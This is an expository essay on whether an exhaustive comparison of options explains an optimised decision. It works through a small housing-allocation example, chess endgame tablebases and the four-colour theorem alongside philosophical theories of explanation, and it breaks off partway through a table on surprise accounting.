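# Explaining a decision when the true reason is exhaustive computation

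## Decisions reached by comparing every option

Many decisions that people once made by judgement are now made by optimisation, in which a computer scores the possible plans and returns the one with the best score. Hospital rotas, delivery routes and housing allocations can all be produced this way. Anyone who asks why the computer returned a particular plan can be told, accurately, that every other plan scored worse. Philosophers of explanation disagree about whether that answer explains anything, and the dispute matters in practice wherever a law or an auditor requires reasons for a machine's decision. Much of the research on explaining AI deals with predictions, as *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) points out, and far less of it deals with what makes one optimal solution easier to understand than another.

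The *objective* is the quantity that a search tries to maximize or minimize, such as total travel time or the number of transplants. The *search space* is the set of options that the search compares, and constraints determine which options are in it. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which a solution assigns a number to each decision variable, each variable represents a concrete choice in the world, and only solutions that satisfy all the constraints are considered. *Exhaustive search* is any procedure that evaluates every option, or provably rules out those it skips, before choosing the best.

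### The housing office

The following invented example has all of these parts and is small enough to work by hand. A housing office has three flats to give to three applicants, and it scores how well each flat suits each applicant from 0 to 10.

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Cleo | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Each applicant gets one flat, so the search space holds six assignments. The office's objective is the sum of the three scores. Writing the flats in the order Ana, Ben, Cleo, so that 2-1-3 means flat 2 for Ana, flat 1 for Ben and flat 3 for Cleo, the totals are these:

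| Assignment | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 9 + 4 + 4 | 17 |
| 1-3-2 | 9 + 3 + 5 | 17 |
| 2-1-3 | 8 + 8 + 4 | 20 |
| 2-3-1 | 8 + 3 + 6 | 17 |
| 3-1-2 | 5 + 8 + 5 | 18 |
| 3-2-1 | 5 + 4 + 6 | 15 |

The computer returns 2-1-3. Ana gets flat 2, although nobody scores higher than she does for flat 1, and she asks why.

### Searching everything and searching less

Working out the sums for six assignments takes a minute, but ten applicants and ten flats would give 3,628,800 assignments, and twenty of each about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. A practical program therefore has to skip most of them. The search is still exhaustive as long as the program proves that each omission cannot change the result.

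Suppose the office has already found the total of 20. If Ana took flat 3, she would contribute 5, and Ben and Cleo could add at most 8 and 6, their best scores for either remaining flat. The total could be no more than 19, so the office can rule out both assignments with Ana in flat 3 without adding them up. With Ana in flat 1, the most the total could be is 9 + 4 + 5 = 18, which rules out two more. Only 2-3-1 still needs to be added up. The conclusion that nothing beats 20 is as secure as it was with the full table. A well-chosen set of prices for the flats proves the same thing without going through assignments.

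The same saving is possible on a far larger scale. The 2007 proof that checkers is a draw under perfect play relies on a database of about 3.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> solved positions, out of about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> in the game, according to figures collected in *Compressed Game Solving* (Considine, 2024). That is fewer than one position in ten million, but the proof is still valid because the omitted positions could not have changed the result for the opening position.

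Other searches use guesses to skip some options. A housing officer might start from the highest score in the table, give Ana flat 1, then give Cleo flat 2 for her 5, and leave Ben with flat 3. The total is 17, three short of the best, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the shortfall. Programs that play Go by Monte Carlo tree search make more refined guesses by playing out a sample of continuations and favouring the moves that do well in it. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, was partly exhaustive. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) recounts that it evaluated every position for a fixed number of moves ahead, with some pruning. At that horizon it had to estimate who stood better. It also had a database of endings with five pieces, and *Learning to Play* (2026) stresses that the values in such databases are exact. The true reason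 for Deep Blue's choice of move could therefore change during a single game, from the move having the best estimate to its being known to be best.

Training a neural network is also a search. Its options are settings of the weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output, and its objective is to make some measure of error small. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error, and stops when the result is good enough. It never compares all the settings, and for a large network nobody can normally show that the final one is the best. The finished network can then produce an output without repeating any comparison. "Every alternative scored lower" would therefore be a false account of a loan refusal that a network computed in one pass from the applicant's file, though it is a true account of Ana's flat. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge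 of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, treat search over actions and optimisation of networks as two separate sources of behaviour that people find hard to follow, but note that systems such as the Go program AlphaGo combine them.

### A chess endgame solved backwards

Chess endings are probably the clearest large example of exhaustive search. An endgame tablebase stores the outcome, under perfect play by both sides, of every position with a given small set of pieces. Programmers build it by *retrograde analysis*, working backwards from positions where the game is over. With White's king and queen against Black's lone king, the pieces can stand in roughly 37,000 ways, not counting mirror images, and either side may be to move.

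1. The computer lists all the positions and marks those in which Black is already in checkmate. One of them has White's king on c6, White's queen on d7 and Black's king on d8. Another has the queen on b7 and Black's king on b8.
2. It takes back White's last move. Every position from which White can move into a marked checkmate counts as a win in one turn. With White's king on c6 and queen on g7, White wins at once if Black's king stands on d8 (queen to d7) or on b8 (queen to b7).
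3. It takes back Black's move before that, under a stricter test. A position with Black to move counts as a loss only if every legal move leads to a position that already bears the mark of a White win. With Black's king on c8 and White's pieces still on c6 and g7, Black has just two moves, to b8 and to d8. Both lead to wins from step 2, so Black loses in two turns.
4. It takes back another White move. With White's king on c5 instead, White can step to c6 and reach the position just marked, which makes a win in three turns.
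5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a round adds no new marks. Whatever remains unmarked is a draw.

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, had put the underlying logic into one equation in 1965, in a short paper that accompanies Haworth (2020), *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables*. Let *f*(*p*) be 1 if position *p*, with White to move, is a win for White, −1 if it is a loss and 0 if it is a draw. Then

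*f*(*p*) = max<sub>White's moves</sub> min<sub>Black's replies</sub> *f*(position after both moves).

White picks the move whose worst consequence is best. Bellman conceded that the equation is impractical for the whole of chess because there are far too many positions. It works for endings because captures and pawn moves are irreversible, so a program can solve the positions with less material first and then treat them as known when a capture leads there. It also helps that a few pieces allow an enormous number of move sequences but relatively few distinct arrangements on the board. Cox (2008), in *Play Chess with God*, calls this the key insight of Ken Thompson, who computed many of the early tables.

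Complete tables now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, kings included. Eight pieces allow about 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> legal positions. In February 2026 the free chess site Lichess announced a partial eight-piece table in *Op1*. The table takes up 63 tebibytes and covers 1.3 per cent of the legal positions, but it covers about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in actual games. Lichess says it does not expect full eight-piece tables soon.

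Step 3 matters most for explanation. One winning move is enough to make a position a win, but a position is a loss only if every move fails. The reason Black loses is therefore a list of failed moves, each of which rests on further lists. With the king on c8, the list has two entries, and anyone can follow it. Some forced wins in the seven-piece tables take more than 500 moves, far more than the strongest human players can follow. The finished table stores only each position's result and, usually, its distance to the win. During a game, a program looks up the positions that its possible moves lead to and plays the move with the best entry, without searching.

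### What Ana might be asking

Ana's "why?" is ambiguous, and a good answer to one reading can leave her no wiser on another.

She may be asking the *process question*, why the system produced this output: "What did your computer do that ended with my name beside flat 2?" The office can reply that the program added up six totals and printed the assignment with the largest. If the program pruned any options, the office should say so. The process question has an answer even when the output is wrong, so if a clerk had mistyped one of Ben's scores, the answer should include that mistake.

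The *optimality question* is why this option is the best under the objective. Ana's version is "Why does the total come out highest with me in flat 2?" The answer depends only on the nine scores, so it would be the same if the office had used another program or guessed 2-1-3. The table of six totals shows that 2-1-3 is best, but whether it also explains why is the main matter in dispute.

Or she may ask a question that arithmetic cannot answer, such as "Why should the total decide, when nobody has a better score for flat 1 than I do?" This is the *justification question* of why this objective and this search space are an acceptable basis for the decision. The office could instead have chosen to make the lowest individual score as high as possible. The winner would then have been 3-1-2, where nobody scores below 5, and Ana would have got flat 3, which suits her least. The office also chose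 the search space. If it had left an empty fourth flat off the list, 2-1-3 would still be the best of the six assignments, and Ana would still have a grievance. Weld and Bansal make the general point that when a planning program has provable guarantees, the proof covers the model of the world that the program searched, so a formally correct plan may still be a disaster if the model's assumptions are false.

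Even in chess, calling a move "best" can need some justification, because the rules define winning but the best move also depends on what the table measures. Lichess explains that some tables count the moves to checkmate and others count the moves to the next winning capture or promotion, so the best move in the same position can differ from one table to another.

### Where such decisions occur, and five views of them

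Decisions of this form are common, and the people they affect ask about them. Lera-Leri and colleagues work with project schedules that minimise the finishing time, and with degree plans that choose each semester's courses to fit the skills a student's preferred job requires. Their sample user wants to know why the plan recommends cybersecurity instead of computational finance. Kidney exchanges match patients who have a willing but incompatible donor with one another's donors, and many look for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. Some school authorities assign places to minimise travel or satisfy as many preferences as possible, though others use matching procedures that don't compute an overall total and so don't fit the pattern. Route planners may be the most familiar case. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver whose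 app proposes an odd detour through a small town because of a street fair twenty blocks away. The route is the best one, but the driver can't see why from the screen, which doesn't show the fair, and the facts that make a route best can be anywhere on the map.

Aristotle distinguished knowing *that* something is so from knowing *why*, and philosophers have argued ever since about what knowing why requires. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) sets that history beside the much younger debate in AI. For decisions like Ana's, the argument leaves five positions. The first is that the search is itself the explanation, so the six totals are the whole reason, and a reader who finds the list too long is objecting only to its length. The second is that an explanation must unify the cases, and six separate sums, though conclusive, give no common reason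 why the other five assignments lose. The third is that an explanation must identify what made the difference, meaning the scores that would have changed the outcome had they been different. The fourth is that an explanation must answer the question asked, so if Ana means "why flat 2 rather than flat 1?", the reply should leave out the assignments that put her in flat 3. The fifth is that a checked result needs no explanation, because once someone Ana has reason to trust has confirmed that no assignment beats 20, she can rely on the result without knowing why it holds.

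## The view that the search is itself the explanation

On this view, the office has fully explained to Ana why 2-1-3 is best once it has shown her all six totals. The view follows quite directly from an account of explanation that dominated mid-twentieth-century philosophy of science, though it can sound like a refusal to explain.

### Ana's flat as a deduction

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the particular conditions that held at the time. Philosophers call this the *deductive-nomological model* ("nomological" comes from the Greek word for law). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, modern discussion of explanation begins with this model. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury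 first drops because the glass warms first and expands, which gives the mercury more room. It then rises because the mercury warms and expands more than the glass did. Both the drop and the rise can be deduced from the laws of expansion and the facts about the thermometer.

They set four conditions. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws that the deduction actually needs. It must be possible, at least in principle, to test the premises by observation, and the premises must be true. Ana's result fits the pattern:

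1. The office's file contains the nine scores in the table.
2. Each applicant gets one flat, which leaves six possible assignments.
3. Whatever scores the file contains, the program returns the assignment with the highest total.
4. By arithmetic, the six totals are 17, 17, 20, 17, 18 and 15, and the 20 belongs to 2-1-3.
5. So the program returns 2-1-3, and Ana gets flat 2.

Line 3 serves as the law. It isn't a law of nature, since the office could replace the program, but Hempel and Oppenheim also applied their model to human affairs. They discussed a collapse in American cotton prices in 1946, which newspapers attributed to one large speculator selling his stocks and smaller ones following in a panic. That explanation relies on regularities about supply, demand and frightened traders, and Hempel and Oppenheim judged it incomplete because nobody could state those regularities precisely. Line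 3 is precise, and it has no exceptions as long as the program works and no two assignments tie for first place.

The requirement of true premises also matters. Suppose a clerk had typed 9 instead of 4 for Ben's score for flat 2. Then 1-2-3 would have come to 22, and Ana would have got flat 1. A deduction from Ben's real score would not give that allocation, so line 1 is about what the file contains.

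The best argument for the view comes from Hempel and Oppenheim, who thought that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, and that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had it in time could have predicted the event. "The car overturned because a tyre burst" fails this test, since much else must be true for a burst tyre to overturn a car. "Ana got flat 2 because it suits her well" also fails, because flat 1 suits her better, and anyone who knew only her own scores would have predicted flat 1. Unlike many short, natural-sounding reasons, the full comparison always yields the result.

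### Reasons that are not causes

Line 4 is arithmetic, and nothing caused 20 to be larger than 18. Some influential work on explaining AI, including a well-known survey by Tim Miller, deals only with causal explanations. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, argues that causal explanations alone leave out part of the truth about automated decisions. A mother can't share 23 strawberries equally among three children because 3 does not divide 23. Biologists give *optimality explanations*, which account for a trait by showing that it is the best available or at an equilibrium. Kasirzadeh's closest case to Ana's is a nurses' rota that a hospital computes by linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. She writes that the mathematics that produced the rota is part of the reason for it.

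She arranges explanations of an automated decision in five levels, from the most general to the most specific. Her example is Nora, a competent job applicant whom a hiring program rejects.

- A *structural* explanation describes how the program represents Nora, which it can do only through measurable features such as the length of her previous jobs.
- A *statistical and optimality* explanation gives the quantity that training minimised and the statistical rules behind the method, such as the law of large numbers.
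- A *correlational* explanation identifies which of her features tend to go with rejection.
- A *causal* explanation identifies which features brought the rejection about.
- An *example-based* explanation compares her with someone else, such as Aron, who has a very similar CV but stayed longer in a job and was successful.

The second level suits Ana's case better than Nora's. Nora's program did its optimising during training, which explains the rule it now applies but explains her rejection only indirectly. Ana's flat, by contrast, is itself part of the optimum. Kasirzadeh limits her discussion to deep learning, so the rota is something of an aside for her, but it is the example that carries over most directly.

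But she only partially supports the view. She calls the optimisation "partly" the reason for the rota and treats her five levels as complementary. She also attaches assumptions to each level that the listener may reject. An institution that believed Nora's dignity was relevant to hiring but impossible to measure would object to an explanation built from measured features, even if every statement in it were true. Ana could likewise accept all six sums and still object to an office that reduces a home to a number from 0 to 10. Her objection raises the justification question, which a deduction from the scores can't answer.

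### When no shorter derivation exists

Ana's six sums are easy to read, but nobody could read the seven-piece chess tables in full, so a defender of the view has to say why such a list should count as an explanation. The philosopher Mark Bedau offers some help. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2003), he calls a system's overall behaviour *weakly emergent* when it follows from simple local rules but can be derived only by working through every step. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008), he bases the idea on what he calls *explanatory incompressibility*.

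Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway and played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Some futures are easy to work out. A square block of four live cells never changes, because each has three live neighbours. It is harder to tell whether the R pentomino, a pattern of just five live cells, will grow for ever, because it churns and throws off debris. It settles down after 1,103 steps, and Bedau maintains that the only way to learn this is to run the rules.

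He denies that this reflects any human weakness. A calculator that never made a mistake and worked many orders of magnitude faster than any person might seem to answer instantly, but it would still have to go through every step, because there is no shorter derivation.

Building a chess table looks rather similar, since some positions get their marks only after hundreds of rounds. If a position's value has no shorter derivation, the shorter reason a critic demands doesn't exist.

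That "if" has to be argued for in each case. Bedau's definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anybody has found them, and he allows that a new Newton might discover a shortcut and show that a property was never emergent. A programmer may therefore have used an exhaustive search only because they knew no better method. Ana's case is compressible, because the program that pruned had to add up only two of the six totals.

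Bedau also gives an example that counts against the view. A *glider* is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. Suppose a jumble of cells happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders, and elsewhere a *glider gun*, a pattern that emits them regularly, produces six more. The step-by-step history of the cells accounts for the gliders in both cases. Bedau thinks there is nothing to add for the jumble. For the gun, the history leaves out that guns always emit gliders, and that any other arrangement of cells that formed the same kind of gun would have produced the same stream. Similarly, in chess, a king and queen beat a lone king from almost any starting position, but a player who traces every branch of the forced win from one position won't find that general fact in any of them. A derivation can evidently be complete and correct and still leave out something that helps explain the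 result.

In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain includes a pattern of this sort in her definition of weak emergence. On her account, a system's overall states must both resist derivation and be algorithmically compressible, meaning that some description shorter than a full listing can reproduce them.

### Deductions that explain nothing

The best-known objections to the deductive-nomological model are deductions that meet its conditions but explain nothing. *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (Salmon, 1989) collects the standard ones, which affect searches to different degrees.

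One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole and the elevation of the sun, and this deduction seems to explain the shadow's length. One can deduce the height of the pole equally well from the length of the shadow and the elevation of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, write out both deductions line by line to show that they have the same form, and conclude that an explanation must be more than a deductive argument.

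This objection does apply to searches. In the chess ending from the previous section, Black is lost with the king on c8 because both available moves, to b8 and d8, lose. A player who looks up c8 in the table and sees that it is a loss can deduce that moving to b8 loses. The deduction is valid, but it reverses the explanation, because Black loses on b8 due to the queen giving checkmate on b7. Similarly, the best total of 20, together with Ana's 8 and Cleo's 4, implies that Ben scores 8 for flat 1, but the total doesn't explain why the flat suits him.

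A defender can repair the view by requiring the deduction to run from scores to totals, and from the positions a move can reach to the position before the move. This order is usually clear in a search. But the repair concedes that deduction alone is not enough. Salmon suggests that the direction in the flagpole case comes from causation, since the pole causes the shadow. Causation can't supply the direction in chess, because no position causes another to be lost. The defender therefore has to accept that some facts depend on others without being caused by them, which is the kind of dependence Kasirzadeh wants researchers to admit.

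The hexed salt example is less damaging. Someone casts a spell on table salt, and the salt dissolves in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so the model's conditions hold, but the spell is irrelevant because all table salt dissolves. The housing office's explanation would have a similar flaw if it added that the program ran on a Tuesday and that on Tuesdays the program returns the highest total. The day is easy to remove, and Salmon says that technical devices can block such examples when the explanation is deductive. A milder kind of irrelevance remains in the exact totals of the five losing assignments. All five belong in the comparison, since an omitted one might have scored 21, but the assignment 3-2-1, which lost with 15, would also have lost with 19.

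Salmon's barometer example doesn't apply to the search. A sharp fall in the reading predicts a storm without explaining it, because the state of the atmosphere produces both. But being best means having the highest of the six totals, so the totals aren't a symptom of 2-1-3 being best. The letter telling Ana which flat she has would be a better parallel to the barometer.

### Which of Ana's questions it answers

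The deduction about Ana ends with what the program returned, but it barely answers the process question, because line 3 is true of any program that reliably finds the highest total, whatever its method. The pruning program, for instance, ruled out 3-2-1 without working out its total. If the office gives Ana the six totals as a record of that run, it correctly explains why 2-1-3 is best but misdescribes what the computer did. A chess program that looks up its move is a more extreme case, because the search took place when somebody built the table, perhaps years earlier and on another machine.

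With the plain program that adds up all six, the two answers are the same, because the record of what the computer did is also a proof that the result is best. This is an advantage of exhaustive search, since a record of the arithmetic inside a neural network normally doesn't prove that the network's result is best.

The scores and the arithmetic are enough to show that 2-1-3 is best, so line 3 isn't needed for that question. But without line 3, the deduction contains nothing that Hempel and Oppenheim would have recognised as a law, and its conclusion is a mathematical statement instead of an event. Strictly, then, their model covers why the program printed 2-1-3, and the defender has to extend it to cover why 2-1-3 is best. Mattioli and colleagues recount that Hempel compared explanation to mathematical proof, which gives this extension some support but doesn't establish that every proof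 explains what it proves.

### Whether length is a defect

Nobody could read the full comparison for twenty applicants. Holders of the view reply that this is a limitation of readers, not a defect in the explanation. They argue that if six totals explain Ana's flat, then the millions of totals for ten applicants explain theirs, because each total plays the same role and it would be strange if adding one more stopped the list from being an explanation. Hempel would have agreed, since according to Mattioli and colleagues he regarded words such as "comprehensible" and "understanding" as outside the logic of explanation. Kasirzadeh has a more practical reason for not limiting how difficult an explanation can be. She warns that if companies need to supply only what a lay person can follow, they may be able to hide the main reason for a decision. The law can still require something shorter, and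 the EU's Court of Justice has held that a person affected by an automated decision is owed something other than a detailed description of every step.

The reply is only half right about length. If Bedau is correct, the shortest derivation has the same number of steps for a person as for his imaginary calculator, so its length is a fact about the problem. Whether that number is too large depends on the reader. Bedau mentions an argument that a person could work through in principle but not in practice, the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map.

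Ana can read her six lines in a minute, but she may still feel that the office has told her that the other five assignments lose but not why. If so, she wants a single reason why all five lose, which a proof that checks each case separately doesn't give, however short it is. There may be no such reason, if her result is what the philosopher Alan Baker calls a mathematical accident.

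## The view that an explanation must unify the cases

On this view, an explanation must give Ana what she wants, a single reason that covers all five losing assignments. Philosophers first worked out what might count as a single reason by studying the laws of physics.

### Fewer facts to take as given

In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), Friedman objected that the deductive model leaves out how a deduction produces understanding. He argued that an explanation must do more than show that an event was to be expected, since a barometer reading can give us reason to expect a storm without explaining it. Hempel had set understanding aside as a matter of individual psychology. Friedman replied that a psychological notion can still be objective, and gave the example of rational belief. Evidence that makes a belief rational for one person makes it rational for anyone who has that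 evidence.

Friedman's own account starts from the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a crowd of moving molecules. Applying the laws of mechanics to the molecules yields the Boyle-Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If that were all, Friedman says, physicists would only have replaced one unexplained fact with another. But the same laws also yield Graham's law about how fast gases diffuse, the amounts of heat that gases absorb, the orbits of the planets and the fall of bodies near the earth. For Friedman, the essence of scientific explanation is this reduction in the number of independent facts that people have to accept as given.

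Anyone could lower the count by joining the Boyle-Charles law to Graham's law with an "and" and calling the result one law. Friedman blocks this by asking whether the parts of a statement can be accepted on separate grounds. These two laws can, so the joined statement still counts as two. Similarly, "2-1-3 beats every other assignment" is one sentence, but if its only support is five separate additions, it is five facts joined together.

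Friedman's exact definition had technical problems, and Kitcher (1981) developed the idea further in *Explanatory Unification*. In his longer 1989 account, *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, he counts patterns of derivation, which are arguments with some of their particular terms replaced by blanks. He argues that science should derive as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible. Kitcher calls the set of derivations that does this best the *explanatory store*. An argument explains its conclusion only if it belongs to the store, so nobody can tell whether an argument is explanatory by examining it alone.

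One of Kitcher's examples closely resembles a failed search. In a party trick, someone winds a telephone cord around a pair of scissors so that it looks knotted. The scissors come free easily after an unobvious first twist, but a victim who misses the twist can struggle for hours. Kitcher thinks a full causal history of the struggle, with every pull and loop recorded, would leave out the central point that the arrangement of the cord makes every attempt of a certain kind fail. The list of Black's losing moves in a chess table is like that record of pulls.

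### Sixteen numbers divisible by 37

Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, uses a puzzle from the *Mathematical Gazette*. On a calculator, the digits 1 to 9 form a square, with 7, 8 and 9 in the top row and 1, 2 and 3 in the bottom row. Writing the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal in either direction, and then in reverse, gives a "calculator number". The bottom row, for example, gives 123321 and 321123. The eight lines, each read in both directions, give sixteen calculator numbers, all divisible by 37.

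Sixteen divisions are enough to prove this: 123321 is 37 × 3333, 741147 is 37 × 20031, and so on. But by the sixteenth, the result seems more puzzling than it did at the start. Another proof removes the puzzle:

1. Along every line of the keypad, the digits rise or fall by equal steps, so they can be written as *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*. For 9, 5, 1, *a* is 9 and *d* is −4.
2. The calculator number is then 100000*a* + 10000(*a* + *d*) + 1000(*a* + 2*d*) + 100(*a* + 2*d*) + 10(*a* + *d*) + *a*.
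3. Collecting terms gives 111111*a* + 12210*d*.
4. This equals 1221(91*a* + 10*d*).
5. Since 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37, every calculator number is a multiple of 37.

This proof treats all sixteen numbers alike and uses a property they share because they come from the keypad. It also applies to other numbers. The digits 1, 3 and 5 don't form a line on the keypad, but they rise by equal steps, so 135531 must also be divisible by 37 (it is 37 × 3663). Dividing each of the sixteen numbers by 37 would have given nobody a reason to expect that.

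On Lange's general account, a proof explains a result when it uses a feature of the problem that resembles whatever makes the result striking. The result about calculator numbers is striking because every one of them has the property, so the explanation must start from something else they all share.

In other cases the striking feature is a symmetry. Suppose a machine picks a number *p* at random between 0 and 1, and someone makes a coin that lands heads with probability *p* and flips it 2,000 times. Every number of heads from 0 to 2,000 has the same probability, 1 in 2,001. A page of calculus proves this, but the symmetry appears only at the end, when the terms happen to cancel. In the better proof, the machine decides each flip by picking another random number between 0 and 1, which counts as heads if it is below *p*. Among the 2,001 numbers picked, *p* is equally likely to have any rank.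 Its rank determines the number of heads, so the result is symmetric because all 2,001 numbers are picked in the same way.

Lange sees no difference between explaining a result and proving it if nothing about the result is striking. His example is the integral of *x*<sup>3</sup> − 5*x* + 2 from 1 to 3, which is 4.

Lange disagrees with Kitcher mainly about where a proof's explanatory power comes from. A reader can appreciate the proof with 1221 in it without considering what else the same pattern would prove. A pattern can also prove many theorems but explain very little. Translating a geometry problem into coordinates and working through the algebra works for a huge range of theorems, so it probably belongs in Kitcher's store, yet mathematicians often find such proofs unilluminating. Lange adds that a new technique can explain an old theorem even if it proves no new ones, whereas Kitcher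 admits a pattern only if it extends what the store covers.

Lange's reliance on what is striking is a problem because different people are struck by different things. He accepts this, and says that beings who noticed other features of a theorem ought to regard other proofs as explanatory. D'Alessandro raises a better objection in *Explanation in Mathematics*. Some facts look like unremarkable coincidences until somebody finds the deep reason for them, so an explanation can evidently exist before anyone thinks to want one.

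### A common reason for Ana's flat

Ana has noticed something striking, since nobody scores higher than she does for flat 1 and she still didn't get it. There is a proof that deals with all six assignments together. Imagine first that all three applicants had Cleo's scores of 6, 5 and 4. Every assignment would then total 15, because it would use each flat once. The real totals differ from 15 only because Ana's and Ben's scores differ from Cleo's:

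| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana compared with Cleo | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| Ben compared with Cleo | +2 | −1 | −1 |

Every total is 15 plus one number from each row. The highest possible total is 15 + 3 + 2 = 20, which requires Ben to have flat 1 and Ana to have flat 1 or flat 2. They can't share, so Ana gets flat 2.

The other five assignments all lose for the same reason: they keep Ben out of flat 1 or put Ana in flat 3. The proof also explains why three of the six totals in the original list are 17. In all three, Ana has flat 1 or flat 2 and Ben is not in flat 1, so the total is 15 + 3 − 1. It also explains why Ana doesn't get flat 1, even though her 9 for it is the highest score in the table. Compared with Cleo, she adds just as much in flat 2, while Ben adds something only in flat 1.

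These particular scores make the proof unusually short. With twenty applicants, there may be no single person who serves so well as a yardstick.

### Results that hold for no common reason

Because this proof exists, Ana's result is not an accident in the sense used in Baker's *Mathematical Accidents and the End of Explanation* (2009). Baker calls a true mathematical generalisation accidental if it has no unified, non-disjunctive proof. A *disjunctive* proof splits the claim into cases and proves each separately, and the more cases it needs, the more disjunctive it is.

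Baker compares an accidental generalisation to an everyday coincidence, such as someone praying for rain and it then raining, though calling a generalisation accidental doesn't mean it might have been false. An atheist will say that the prayer and the rain have unrelated causes, so nothing explains why they happened together. A generalisation can be more or less accidental, because its proof may need two cases or two thousand. Baker offers his definition only as a sufficient condition, since proofs can fail to explain in other ways.

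When mathematicians call a pattern an accident, that judgment is usually provisional. John McKay noticed that 196,884, a coefficient in a function used to study elliptic curves, is also the sum of two basic numbers associated with the Monster, an enormous group of symmetries. Many mathematicians at first thought this was a coincidence. Richard Borcherds later proved that the two subjects are connected, work for which he won a Fields Medal in 1998.

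The digits of *e*, the base of natural logarithms, are a more likely example of a fact that has no reason. The number begins 2.718281828, so the block 1828 occurs twice in the first ten digits. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, whom Lange quotes, puts the odds of such an early repetition in random digits at one in several thousand. Anybody can derive the digits by adding up 1 + 1/1! + 1/2! + 1/3! and so on, but that sum contains nothing resembling a repeated block and doesn't involve base ten, the system in which the repetition appears. Lange concludes that there is no reason why the digits repeat. Baker also treats the repetition as a coincidence, though he concedes that the two occurrences aren't entirely separate, since working out the later digits requires the earlier ones.

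Someone who regards an exhaustive search as its own explanation will say that the sum explains the digits. Lange and Baker would say that the sum proves what the digits are, but that nothing explains them. If a large search returns a winner of this kind, by their standard there is no reason it is optimal beyond the calculation.

### The four-colour theorem

Baker's main example of a proved accident is the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with the help of a computer. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest regions. Appel and Haken showed that every such smallest map would have to contain at least one of 1,476 arrangements of regions. They also showed that none of these arrangements, called *reducible configurations*, can occur in a smallest map, because each could be replaced by something simpler. The computer checked each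 one separately. Baker infers that, on the best evidence available, the theorem is accidental.

*The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) records two easily confused complaints about this proof. The first is that nobody can survey it. It took 1,200 hours of computing, and the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that relying on a machine like this turns a proof into something like an experiment. The second, from the mathematician Paul Halmos, is that "we don't learn anything from the proof". It doesn't indicate why the number is four and not, say, thirteen.

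Halmos also distrusted the computer, so one person can hold both views, but the two need different remedies. Software that checked every step could settle whether the proof is correct without explaining why four colours are enough. A proof that anyone can survey may still explain nothing, as the sixteen divisions by 37 show. According to Baker, mostly philosophers worried about whether the proof could be surveyed, while mathematicians were dissatisfied mainly because it doesn't explain the result.

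Later work has improved the proof without removing the second complaint. In 1996 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas cut the number of configurations to 633, but Thomas still said that the theorem was not fully understood. The earlier proofs guarantee only one place where a program can simplify a map. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) guarantees a number of such places proportional to the size of the map. A program can therefore simplify many places at once and colour a map of *n* regions in time proportional to *n* log *n*, rather than *n*<sup>2</sup> as in the 1996 method. This advances knowledge of how to colour maps, but the proof still relies on reducible configurations.

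Seymour has said he would like instead to know the "real" reason, something about flatness that makes four colours enough. His candidate is a conjecture that Hugo Hadwiger made in 1943 about networks of points and links, in which linked points must have different colours. Hadwiger conjectured that four colours are enough for any network that can't be reduced, by deleting and merging, to five points that are all linked to one another, that five colours are enough if it can't be reduced to six such points, and so on. The four-colour theorem is equivalent to one case of this conjecture.

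Seymour suggested in 2016 that the general conjecture, if true, would explain the theorem. D'Alessandro points out in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof* that nobody then had much idea what a proof of the conjecture would look like, and that the proof might have turned out to be another mass of cases. If Seymour was right, a general fact can supply the common reason even when its own proof is disjunctive, and Baker's definition would then class some explicable results as accidents.

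### Measuring surprise in bits

Baker measures disjunctiveness by counting cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to verify that neural networks won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations, proposed a finer measure in its 2024 *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It adds the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning the number of things that had to work out for no apparent reason, to the surprise that remains in the result once one has the explanation. Both are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. A lower total means a better explanation.

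ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, feed both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 combinations of input values.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
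| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
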